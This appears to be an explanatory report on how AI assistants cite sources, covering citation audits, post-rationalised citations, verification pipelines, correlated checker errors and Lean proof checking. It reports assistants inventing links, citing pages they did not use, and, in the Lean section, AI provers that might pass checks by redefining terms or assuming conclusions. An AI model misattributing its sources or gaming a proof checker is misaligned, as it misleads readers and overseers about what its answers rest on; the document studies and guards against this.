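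### Where a statement comes from

One short answer can combine statements from several sources. Suppose a user says they are leaving from Cambridge and asks about the last train to Ely. The assistant replies that the train leaves at 11.04 pm, that the journey takes about a quarter of an hour, and that they should therefore reach Ely by 11.20. The user supplied the starting point, and the assistant retrieved the departure time from a timetable. The journey length came from training data, and the model inferred the arrival time. The timetable may have expired and the model may have misremembered the journey length, and an error in either would make the arrival time wrong too.

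Software around the model can record what the user typed and which pages were fetched. But the record doesn't show whether a particular sentence is based on those pages or on the model's memory, because the model produces both kinds of sentence in the same way.

The system must then judge whether the source is good enough, which depends on the question as well as the page. A 2019 timetable is a good source for a history of the line but not for tonight's departures. Finally, the system must show the source so that the reader can find the relevant passage. An assistant can fail at this step even after reading the right page, for example by linking to the site's homepage instead.

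### How systems attach sources

Most products cite sources while they retrieve them. The software labels each page it gives the model, instructs the model to write the label after any sentence that relies on that page, and then turns the labels into links. When the software supplies the addresses, the links lead to pages that existed when it fetched them, but a model that generates an address itself can make one up, just as it can make up other facts.

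A system can also write the answer first and look for support afterwards. It splits the answer into sentences, runs a search for each and attaches the page that fits best. This works with any model, including one that answered from memory. But a search that starts from a sentence tends to find pages that support it.

Neither method shows which training document a remembered fact came from. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa and colleagues gave each training document a unique identifier, trained a small model on the documents and identifiers together, and then taught it to give the identifier along with its answer. It worked on synthetic documents. But a model has to recall the identifier just as it recalls the fact, so it can get the identifier wrong too.

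OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models for long word-for-word matches with a finished answer. The data is public, and the tool searches trillions of tokens of it within seconds, without relying on the model's memory. A match shows that the wording was in the training data, but the developers warn users not to treat the matching documents as the cause of the answer or as citations for it. The matching text can be false, and the search may find no match for a true sentence that the model has reworded. The method also needs the full training data, which the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish.

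### Five tests for a citation

| Test | How a citation can fail |
|---|---|
| It exists | The model invented the link or the paper |
| A reader can reach it | It sits behind a paywall, or the link leads only to a homepage |
| It supports the claim | The page covers the subject but does not contain the figure |
| The model used it | The model wrote the sentence from memory and added the page |
| It is reliable | The page is out of date, satirical or wrong |

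A program can easily run the first test by requesting the address or looking up an identifier in a database. The test of support requires reading the source fairly to see whether it states or implies the claim. A reader cannot run the fourth test, and the fifth usually requires some knowledge of the subject.

Many audits stop at the first test because it takes the least work, but even that test can give wrong results. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models did not lead to a source, and attributed this to models inventing identifiers. The second version withdraws that explanation. The audit software had extracted the references from PDF files, and an identifier that loses a space during extraction looks just like an invented one. A high rate of "fake" references therefore means little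 until someone has checked a sample by hand.

### Citation recall and precision

Two measures summarise how well the citations in an answer support it:

- citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support / all sentences that make a factual claim
- citation precision = citations that help to support their sentence / all citations

Recall falls when claims have no support, while citations that don't help support a claim lower precision. If a sentence needs two sources together, both count as helping. The table shows these measures for an invented answer about a town library, with five sentences and five sources, A to E.

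| Sentence | Sources cited | What the sources contain | Sentence supported? | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The library opened in 1908. | A | A gives 1908 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| A local brewer paid for it. | A, B | A names the brewer; B lists opening hours | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| It burned down in 1952 and reopened in 1954. | C, D | C reports the fire; D reports the reopening | Yes | 2 of 2 |
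| About 200,000 people visit each year. | E | E gives 120,000 | No | 0 of 1 |
| It closes on Mondays. | None | – | No | – |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations help, so precision is 67%.

A developer who looked at only one of these figures could improve it without making the answer better. Removing the useless citations to B and E would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 60%. Attaching all five sources to every sentence would raise recall to 80%, because B's opening hours would then support the sentence about Mondays. But precision would fall to 20%, since only 5 of the 25 citations would help, and the reader would have to search five pages for each fact. Citing B for the Monday closing and correcting the number of visitors would improve the answer itself.

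Neither measure depends on whether a claim is true. If source A has the wrong year, the first sentence still counts as supported. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang used both measures to audit four early AI search products and found an average recall of 51.5% and a precision of 74.5%. Answers that people rated as more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations, so a reader's impression of an answer was evidently not a good guide to how well its citations supported it. Those products are now long out of date.

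### When a supporting citation is a rationalisation

Suppose the model learned in training that the library opened in 1908. It writes this from memory, then cites a retrieved page that gives the same year. The page supports the sentence, but the model would have written 1908 without it. Wallat and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved documents.) They estimated that up to 57% of the citations in their experiment did not reflect real use of the source.

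Researchers can test whether a model used the page it cites by editing the page. If they change a year on the page from 1908 to 1911 and the model still answers 1908 with a link to that page, it wasn't using the page for the year. If the answer changes to 1911, the model was using the page. Deleting the page is a weaker test, because a model that used the page may also have learned the year in training and can still give it.

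Post-rationalisation may do no harm to a reader who only wants to know whether one sentence is true, because a good page that gives 1908 is evidence for 1908 however the model came to choose it. But a model that starts with its answer can skip three pages that give 1911 and link to the only one that gives 1908. The reader then sees the same single link they would have seen if all the pages had agreed. A model that answers from memory will also keep giving the same answer after the library fixes an error on its website, whereas an answer based on the page would change.

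### News answers

In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of a passage. Columbia Journalism Review published the results that March in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and copied a passage from each article, choosing passages for which an ordinary Google search returned the original within its first three results. They then gave the passages to the tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

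The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 replies and never declined to answer. For some tools, many of the errors were in the links. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, and it often invented an address even when it had named the right article. The marking scheme counted a right article with a wrong address as partially incorrect, so the 94% figure probably overstates how often Grok 3 failed to recognise the article.

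The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more articles right than the free versions, but also more wrong, because they declined less often. Agreements with publishers did not guarantee good citations. Hearst, which owns the *San Francisco Chronicle*, had a partnership with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified one of the newspaper's ten passages and gave no URL for it. The test is limited because the researchers ran each query once and few people use a chatbot to find the origin of a passage they already have. But it directly tests the first part of source awareness, and in early 2025 the tools did badly on a task that a search engine handled easily.

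The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested AI assistants on more ordinary questions. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", to the free versions of four assistants. Journalists rated 2,709 answers. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 31% of the answers had a significant sourcing fault, meaning that sources were missing, did not support the text or could not be verified. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. More than half of the faulty answers came from Gemini, and the average rate for the other three was about 18%.

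Gemini's main fault was naming sources without linking to them. In 54% of its answers, it used phrases such as "according to CBC News" with a link to another outlet or no link at all. No other assistant did so in more than 4% of answers. Each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have only appeared to follow it. But all four assistants received the same instruction, so it can't fully explain Gemini's higher rate.

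The journalists found failures of nearly every kind:

- Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced links to pages that did not exist. Some appeared to belong to the broadcasters' own sites, and Norway's NRK feared that readers would think it had quietly removed articles.
- ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF detailed figures on Chinese exports, many of which were in neither of the sources it cited.
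- Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, and referred to only three. The others included an article on first-class train seats and one on a mumps outbreak in 2012.
- Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

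Finland's Yle called references of the second kind "ceremonial citations", because they give an impression of research without supporting the text.

The raters were judging how assistants treated the work of the raters' own employers, which may have made them stricter than other readers. Assistants also improved on the BBC's questions, where the share of answers with a significant fault of any type fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. Significant problems were more common with sourcing (31% of answers) than with accuracy (20%), and this comparison does not depend much on how strict the raters were. At least 11% of answers were therefore reasonably accurate but so poorly sourced that a reader could not have used the sources to check them.

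### Research references

Invented references were once the most noticeable fault in research written with AI. In *Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time*, Mallett (2025) describes an experiment at Deakin University in Australia in which ChatGPT wrote six literature reviews on mental health. Of the 176 references, 35 (19.9%) were to works that did not exist, and 64 of the 141 real ones contained errors. ChatGPT supplied a DOI, the permanent identifier of a scholarly paper, for nearly all the invented works. In 64% of those cases, the DOI led to a real paper on an unrelated topic, so a working link did not prove that the reference was genuine.

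Invented citations are much rarer in systems that search while they write. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) is a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions for AI agents, models that use search and other tools over many steps. An audit of 4,863 citations from these agents found about 35 invented identifiers, or 0.7%. The identifiers existed 99.6% of the time for Qwen3.6 and 99.8% for DeepSeek-V4, but only 84.7% for GLM-5.1. Judging by the margin of error for that last figure, GLM-5.1 supplied only about 157 of the citations but roughly 24 of the 35 invented identifiers. Most of these were clinical trial registration numbers that it had produced from memory instead of looking up.

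The audit has a second stage, because a real identifier may belong to the wrong paper. A language model reads the title and abstract of each cited record and decides whether it supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. *OpenBioRQ* counts a real record that fails this check as a misattribution, and warns that an audit without this stage would wrongly find the citations excellent. The stage has its own weaknesses. The judge sees only the abstract, so it will mark a claim as unsupported if the claim rests on a detail in the full text. The main judge, GLM-5.1, was also one of the models under test.

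Shin and colleagues had three models write 270 cardiology reviews with web search on, then checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, the main index of medical papers. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports that 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references were faulty, compared with 29.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 29.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. In 77% of the faults, a valid PubMed number led to a completely different article, and only 0.6% were invented references. Heavily researched topics had about as many faults as obscure ones, but the difference was close to statistically significant (p = 0.052), so popularity may still matter a little.

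Other results vary widely with the system and the definition. *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, a comparison of six medical research systems, found hallucinated citations at rates from 2.9% to 36.8%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark that tested whether cited web pages supported the claims attached to them. The pages did so 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, based on real use of Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

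Search has therefore nearly eliminated invented sources, but models still cite real sources that don't support their claims. This is expected, because a database lookup can confirm that a source exists, but checking that it supports a claim requires reading it. All these audits tested models older than Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, which may do better.

### Choosing between sources

In February 2026, researchers at Stanford University tested six chatbots on each day's news for two weeks. They wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day reports by six of the BBC's regional services and collected 12,600 answers. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that the best three models answered 94% to 96% correctly. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always took the right answer from it.

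Most of the 1,497 wrong answers came from problems in the search. In 38.8% of them the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough, and in 32.7% it had answered from a page on the same subject with different facts. For example, the BBC's Hindi service had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. One model found an English-language industry site that gave the more widely quoted 10% to 12%, and answered 10%. A reader who checked a citation to that site would have found support for the answer and no sign that the question was about another report. The model may also have drawn the common figure from its training data and merely found a page that matched it.

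Substitution affected some languages more than others. Average accuracy was 79.3% for Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% for the other five services. For questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited the English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Language models sorted the errors into categories, so the shares are approximate. The multiple-choice format also made the chatbots look more accurate, since their accuracy was 16 to 17% lower when they answered in their own words.

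A system's choice of sources depends on legal access as well as quality. Grok 4 linked to the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none, even though all the questions came from BBC reports. The BBC restricts automated access to its site and has threatened legal action against companies that ignore the restrictions. Stanford HAI infers that systems from companies that comply will cite the BBC less, however well their search works. A model's failure to cite a good source is therefore weak evidence that it didn't recognise the source as good.

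The EBU and BBC study contains clearer failures of judgement. ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a Czech site that the country's military intelligence service had identified as a channel for Russian disinformation. Gemini used an eBay listing as a source on Chinese exports, and Perplexity took part of an answer about Tesla from a satirical column without saying it was satire. Yle's journalists observed that assistants presented blogs and social media posts alongside established news organisations with no sign that they differed in credibility.

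A fixed list of trusted sites can build in some judgement. Zhang and colleagues used one in the automatic version of their provenance panel. Government and university sites, Wikipedia and major news outlets received a weight of 1, Reddit, Quora, Medium and Twitter received 0.1, and everything else received 0.5. The software then added up the relevant sources for each claim. By itself, this measure of evidence separated hallucinations from other answers slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.47 on 200 answers. Zhang and colleagues explain that popular misconceptions also have many sources. A list also rates whole sites, and the quality of a site's pages can vary. Ukraine's public broadcaster told the EBU that the Ukrainian-language Wikipedia often contains errors, and the satirical column on Tesla came from a respectable publisher.

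A link to a genuine, reliable official page does not ensure that an answer is correct, since the page could be about the wrong year or country. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026 and had people assess the answers on five criteria, including transparency, which covers citing good sources and expressing uncertainty. Full Fact reports in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that many answers were accurate and that none repeated the central falsehoods about sensitive topics such as asylum support. But the chatbots were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources, and they sometimes presented a superseded policy or figure as current. Several also gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

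Chatbots show signs of progress in handling deliberate propaganda. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They built questions around false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. False stories that fact-checkers have already examined are probably easier to handle than an ordinary page with an outdated figure, because a search can also find the debunking.

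Sources that look reliable are becoming less dependable. An audit published in *The Lancet* of nearly 2.5 million medical papers found that about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a work that does not exist. The rate was one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). A chatbot can therefore retrieve a real paper from a real journal and repeat a claim whose cited source is fabricated, although one false reference does not make the paper's findings wrong.

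### Does a reliable answer need a source?

A statement can be true without a source, so a system can be reliable without showing any. The models that took the AA-Omniscience test had no pages to cite, and the best still answered most questions correctly. Researchers can measure how often a model is right without citations, by testing it on questions with known answers. Readers can also check some statements without a source, by redoing a sum or seeing whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

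But a model's good average accuracy doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. If the answer cites a source, a reader can check it and might object that the page is old, or that it concerns England when the reader lives in Scotland. If the answer has no source, a reader who doubts it can only ask the model again, and the model may repeat the same error.

People accept much of what doctors and teachers say without asking for references. But they can usually ask how the person knows, and the person remembers at least roughly where they learned it. A model asked the same question generates more plausible text. Unless the system has kept a record of its sources or searches again, its account of them may be as unreliable as the original answer.

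*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes a strict standard for research agents. Every key claim should link to specific evidence, the system should show contradictions between sources instead of hiding them, and checking should take little enough effort to do at scale. The last condition is easy to neglect. A link to a 300-page report may support a sentence, but few readers will search the report for the relevant line. With a page number or a short quotation, they can check the claim in seconds.

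Applying such a standard to every sentence would have drawbacks. Naboulsi's experiment with prompts that asked for citations suggests that a model required to cite may invent sources or add unnecessary ones. The standard would also favour knowledge already online. Zhang and colleagues warn that readers may take "unverified" to mean "untrue", which would count against oral history, languages with few web pages and findings too new for anyone else to have reported.

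A more workable rule is that the system should show where each important claim came from, and cite a page only where it has one. In the reply about trains, the departure time would link to the timetable. A note would say that the model had not looked up the 15-minute journey time, and the reply would show that the arrival time was calculated from these two figures. The reader would then know to check the journey time. This requires the system to identify which statements came from memory, which is the hardest ability to build.

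### Trust in citations that do not support the text

Citations can make people trust an answer even if they never open them. In an experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had people ask questions and gave them replies from a commercial chatbot. The replies had zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Participants reported more trust in replies with citations, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations reported less trust.

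The second result is harder to interpret than the first because participants chose whether to check the sources, and those who did may already have doubted the answer. The researchers controlled who saw citations, so the first result is better evidence that the links themselves raised trust. The study measured self-reported trust, and participants might have been more careful with an answer that mattered to them.

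Outside experiments, most people seem not to check sources. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (2026), Reeves reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Another *Press Gazette* article by Reeves, *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (2026), reports a survey that ties trust in AI answers to the news organisations they name. *Press Gazette* writes for publishers, who would like AI companies to believe this, but the survey result fits with what Ding and colleagues found. If readers respond to the name of a source and not to its contents, a false attribution to a respected outlet will be more persuasive than no attribution.

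The outlet can also lose trust. In BBC research that the EBU and BBC cite, 42% of British adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors. An invented link to NRK's website could therefore harm NRK, which had no part in the answer.

These findings suggest that user satisfaction is a bad measure of citation quality. Adding links to every answer will probably raise users' trust whether or not the linked pages support the text. The minority of readers who open the links can see when a page doesn't support a claim, but the rest are protected only if a person or program checks the page against the claim before they see the answer.

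## Checking claims before they reach the reader

Verification means checking each claim the model has written against evidence, then keeping, correcting or removing it. Retrieval happens earlier and gives the model pages to write from, but the model can misread or ignore them. A confidence score, such as agreement among repeated samples, comes from the model itself, so it stays high when the model has firmly learned an error. Verification can catch such an error if the evidence comes from outside the model.

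Measuring citation recall and precision is a narrower task than verifying claims. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that a test of whether cited pages support the text skips every claim without a citation. The test also passes a claim whose source is out of date or conflicts with other research.

### From a paragraph to a set of verdicts

A verification pipeline splits an answer into claims, checks each one against evidence, and corrects or removes those that fail. Most steps use a language model with instructions specific to that step, and a search engine or document collection supplies the evidence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) calls this scheme "decompose-then-verify".

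Suppose an assistant writes this about an invented lighthouse keeper: "Ada Marsh took charge of the Northgate lighthouse in 1921. She rescued eleven sailors in her first winter and received a medal for it. The lighthouse is the finest on the coast."

| Step | What happens in the example | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Split the text into claims | The second sentence becomes a claim about a rescue and a claim about a medal | The program drops "for it", so nothing checks that the medal was for the rescue |
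| Make each claim stand alone | "She" becomes "Ada Marsh, keeper of the Northgate lighthouse" | The program links a pronoun to the wrong person |
| Choose which claims to check | The program skips "the finest on the coast" as an opinion | It also skips a checkable claim that sounds like an opinion, such as "the most visited" |
| Find evidence | A search returns a page of local history | The page is about a different Northgate |
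| Judge the claim | The page says nine sailors, which contradicts the claim, and does not mention a medal | The judge sees that the page describes the rescue and overlooks the number |
| Revise, remove or flag | The program changes eleven to nine and marks the medal as unconfirmed | It deletes the rescue but leaves "received a medal for it" |

Many pipelines label claims only as supported or not supported, so they would treat the medal the same as the wrong number of sailors. The evaluation pipeline in *Stick to What You Know* (2026) can also label a claim "not known" if the evidence neither confirms nor refutes it. This third label is useful because Marsh may well have received a medal that no web page mentions.

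These pipelines began as a way to grade models. *FActScore* (2023) split a text into "atomic facts", each containing one piece of information, and calculated the share that a chosen source supported. SAFE (2024) checked each fact with up to five Google searches instead of a fixed source. In chain-of-verification (2024), Dhuliawala and colleagues used checking to correct answers, not just grade them. Their model wrote questions about its own draft, answered them and revised the draft.

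### What a check gains and what it costs

Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, and each has a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A checker then examines every claim, and the system removes those it rejects. If f is the share of claims that are false and m is the share of false claims that the checker misses, the chance that no false claim remains among n claims is

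(1 − f·m)ⁿ

The table uses a checker that catches 80% of false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. With two checkers, the system removes a claim if either rejects it.

| Checking | False claims missed | Answers free of errors | True claims lost, out of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 36% | 0 |
| One checker | 20% | 82% | 1.9 |
| Two checkers with independent errors | 4% | 96% | 3.6 |
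| Two checkers with identical errors | 20% | 82% | 1.9 |

A single checker more than doubles the share of error-free answers. But about 70% of the claims it rejects are true (an average of 1.9 true claims and 0.8 false ones), because true claims outnumber false ones by 19 to 1. A system that searches again or flags the rejected claims will therefore keep many more true claims than one that deletes them.

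The calculation also assumes that errors within an answer are independent, but they often cluster. For example, a model that confuses two people with the same name will get several claims wrong at once. For the same overall error rate, clustering would leave more answers free of errors, and the others would contain more errors each.

### How recent systems perform

In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared their system with earlier ones. VeriScore checks only claims that evidence could settle. FIRE keeps searching until it can judge a claim, and VeriFastScore searches once per sentence and judges all the claims together. EAVer groups claims about the same person or thing and skips the search when it is confident about a whole group. Otherwise, it searches and keeps notes that it can reuse for related claims.

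The table shows results on FaStFact-Bench, a test set that people labelled. The balanced score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a system identifies supported and unsupported claims. The number of searches is an average over two test sets.

| System | Searches per answer | Balanced score (out of 100) | False claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50% |
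| FIRE | 37.7 | 69.3 | 48% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36% |
| EAVer, using Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 74.1 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 72.2 | 42% |

Every system missed more than a third of the false claims. If EAVer's miss rate of 36% applied to the 20-claim answer, 70% of such answers would be free of errors, compared with 51% at SAFE's miss rate of 66%. EAVer's main advantage is that it made about a fifth as many searches as VeriFastScore while missing almost the same share of false claims.

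Claude Opus 4.8 outscored all five older pipelines without searching, partly because those pipelines ran on the older GPT-4.1. But on the other test set, it missed 69% of false claims. Qwen3-8B, the small model inside EAVer, missed 90% of false claims on FaStFact-Bench before it was trained to search and judge.

Searching does not always help with claims that sound familiar. On the second test set, EAVer's verdicts were right for 85% of the claims it was highly confident about, 80% of those it had low confidence in and 67% of those in between. Zheng and colleagues suggest that moderately familiar claims lead to broad searches. For example, a search on whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, and a model can easily mix up the years.

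Huang and colleagues tested checkers on research reports, where the evidence for a claim may be spread across a long paper. Their system, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, finds relevant documents and asks follow-up questions about the details. Using GPT-5, it judged 87% of claims correctly. Its published scores imply that it caught about 80% of false claims and rejected about 8% of true ones, rates similar to those of the checker in the 20-claim calculation.

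With GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval was right 83% of the time but was expensive, at $1.16 per claim, or about $23 for a 20-claim answer. Checking related claims in groups of ten lowered the cost to $0.21 per claim and the accuracy to 76%.

SAFE also caught about 80% of false claims in these reports, but it rejected 59% of the true ones. Checkers of this type read only short search extracts and often mark a claim as unsupported when the search fails. In the 20-claim example, SAFE would produce as many error-free answers as DeepFact-Eval, but would delete about 11 of the 19 true claims. On FaStFact-Bench, it instead accepted most false claims. A developer therefore needs to measure both kinds of error on the material the system will check.

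### Checkers that make the same mistakes

How much a second checker helps depends on how often it misses the same false claims as the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If two checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

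If two checkers each miss 20% of false claims, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. That share is 4% with no correlation and rises to 20% with perfect correlation, when the second checker adds nothing.

Gorbett and colleagues measured these correlations in 15 openly available models that judged the same claims, using both the models' written verdicts and probes on their activations. With one type of probe, the correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At these values, 91% and 92% of answers in the 20-claim example would be free of errors, compared with 96% for independent checkers, so switching to another family gains only about one percentage point. In the study's data, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they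 came from different families. With another type of probe, the different-family pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs.

Adding more checkers does not solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to what the judge in a pipeline does. If k judges have an average error correlation r, they are worth about

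k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6.

A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar limit when checking product data, where 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. That panel still outperformed each of its members, so a vote can help a little.

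Better models may share more of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models. Using a different kind of model as a judge may not avoid shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised judging model.

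#### When a model checks its own work

A model leaves out many falsehoods that it can detect, so the false claims that remain in its answer are mostly ones it rates as plausible. If the same model checks the answer without new evidence, it will tend to rate them the same way again. It may score much higher on a general fact-checking test, because that test includes errors made by other models and people. Suppose it catches 80% of false claims on the test but only 30% of its own. In the 20-claim example, checking its own answers would raise the share that are error-free from 36% to 49%, whereas an 80% catch rate would raise it to 82%.

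In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy improves across 37 models if a model keeps producing answers until a checker accepts one. Models gained least from checking their own answers, a little more from a checker in the same family and most from a checker in another family. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in their own family. Part of the reason may be that reasoning models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' outputs.

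Lu and colleagues had one model check another's answers, while Gorbett and colleagues compared two checkers on claims that neither had written. This difference may explain why Gorbett and colleagues found only a small benefit from changing model families. A developer should therefore avoid using the writing model or a close relative as the checker, but shouldn't expect much from adding a third model from yet another company. Giving the checker evidence that the writing model didn't have is likely to help more. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains in mathematics and logic, so the benefit of using an unrelated checker may be smaller for factual claims.

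#### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Agreement between two checkers doesn't show whether both are right or both are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues propose testing them with pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both checkers accept both claims, they must share an error, which can be detected without knowing the right answer. The method gives only a minimum for shared errors, because it misses cases where both checkers consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

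Tests of checkers can miss errors in the same way. Huang and colleagues re-examined cases in which DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the answer key of SciFact, a set of scientific claims. They found many of the disputed labels questionable and raised their estimate of the system's accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. But they did not re-examine the cases where the system and the key agreed, so any errors the two shared still counted as correct.

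### Databases, experts and other checkers

| Checker | What it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | Finds slips and contradictions at little cost | Accepts its own plausible errors |
| Another model | Catches some errors that the writer would repeat | Shares many errors with the writer and other checkers |
| Database or calculator | Gives exact answers that do not depend on a model's beliefs | Covers few claims, and a wrong query gives a wrong verdict |
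| Human expert | Can judge context and the quality of evidence | Is slow and misses errors in long texts |
| Formal proof checker | Confirms that every step of a proof is valid | Cannot tell whether the statement means what its author intended |

Where a calculator or a timetable database applies, it is a better second checker than a language model because it doesn't make the same kinds of mistakes. But a model usually still has to turn the claim into a query, and it can get the query wrong. If it looks up Saturday's trains to check a claim about Sunday, the database can return an accurate Saturday time that appears to confirm a false claim.

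Experts can be unreliable when they check claims alone. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from research reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among those claims. The experts judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. About four in five of the hidden claims were false, so if answers were marked only as true or false, an expert who rejected every one would have scored higher.

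The experts did much better when they reviewed an AI checker's verdicts and reasons. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over three rounds with increasingly strong checkers. A second look alone doesn't explain the improvement, because in the first of these rounds the experts never corrected a mistake when the AI was also wrong. They adopted a correct AI verdict in 22.4% of cases and were misled by a wrong one in 2.8%.

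Building the set of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert work, or about 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, an expert would need a full working day to check a research answer with 20 claims. It therefore makes sense to run automated checkers first and have experts review only the disputed claims and a random sample of the rest. The sample can catch errors that all the checkers share, which would not show up as disputes.

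### Formal proof checking

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules, and it rejects a faulty proof however convincing it looks.

An AI system might still pass the check by cheating, for example by redefining a term so that the statement becomes trivial, or by assuming the conclusion. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes how their benchmark of 68 open problems guards against this. A program called Comparator requires the proved statement to match a trusted copy exactly, allows only Lean's three standard axioms and runs the proof through the kernel again. Readers then have to trust only the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment in which it runs.

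They also have to trust that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Software translated some of the benchmark's problems into Lean, and Bloom reviewed each translation. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the mathematician Paul Erdős sometimes worded his problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version.

In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a valid Lean proof of a weaker version of Erdős problem 124. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone to confirm the formal statement before people got carried away. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had left out a key condition, which made the problem follow from a known result.

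*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how small the difference can be, using the sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". A correct Lean version has to state that the set is not empty, which mathematicians take for granted, because the claim is false without this condition. Another version swaps the order of "there is" and "for every", so it means only that for each value of the function there is some value at least as large. This is always true, since each value is at least as large as itself. Lean would reject any proof of the false version but accept a proof of the trivial one. In a pilot study, 19% of machine translations of graduate-level mathematics changed the meaning.

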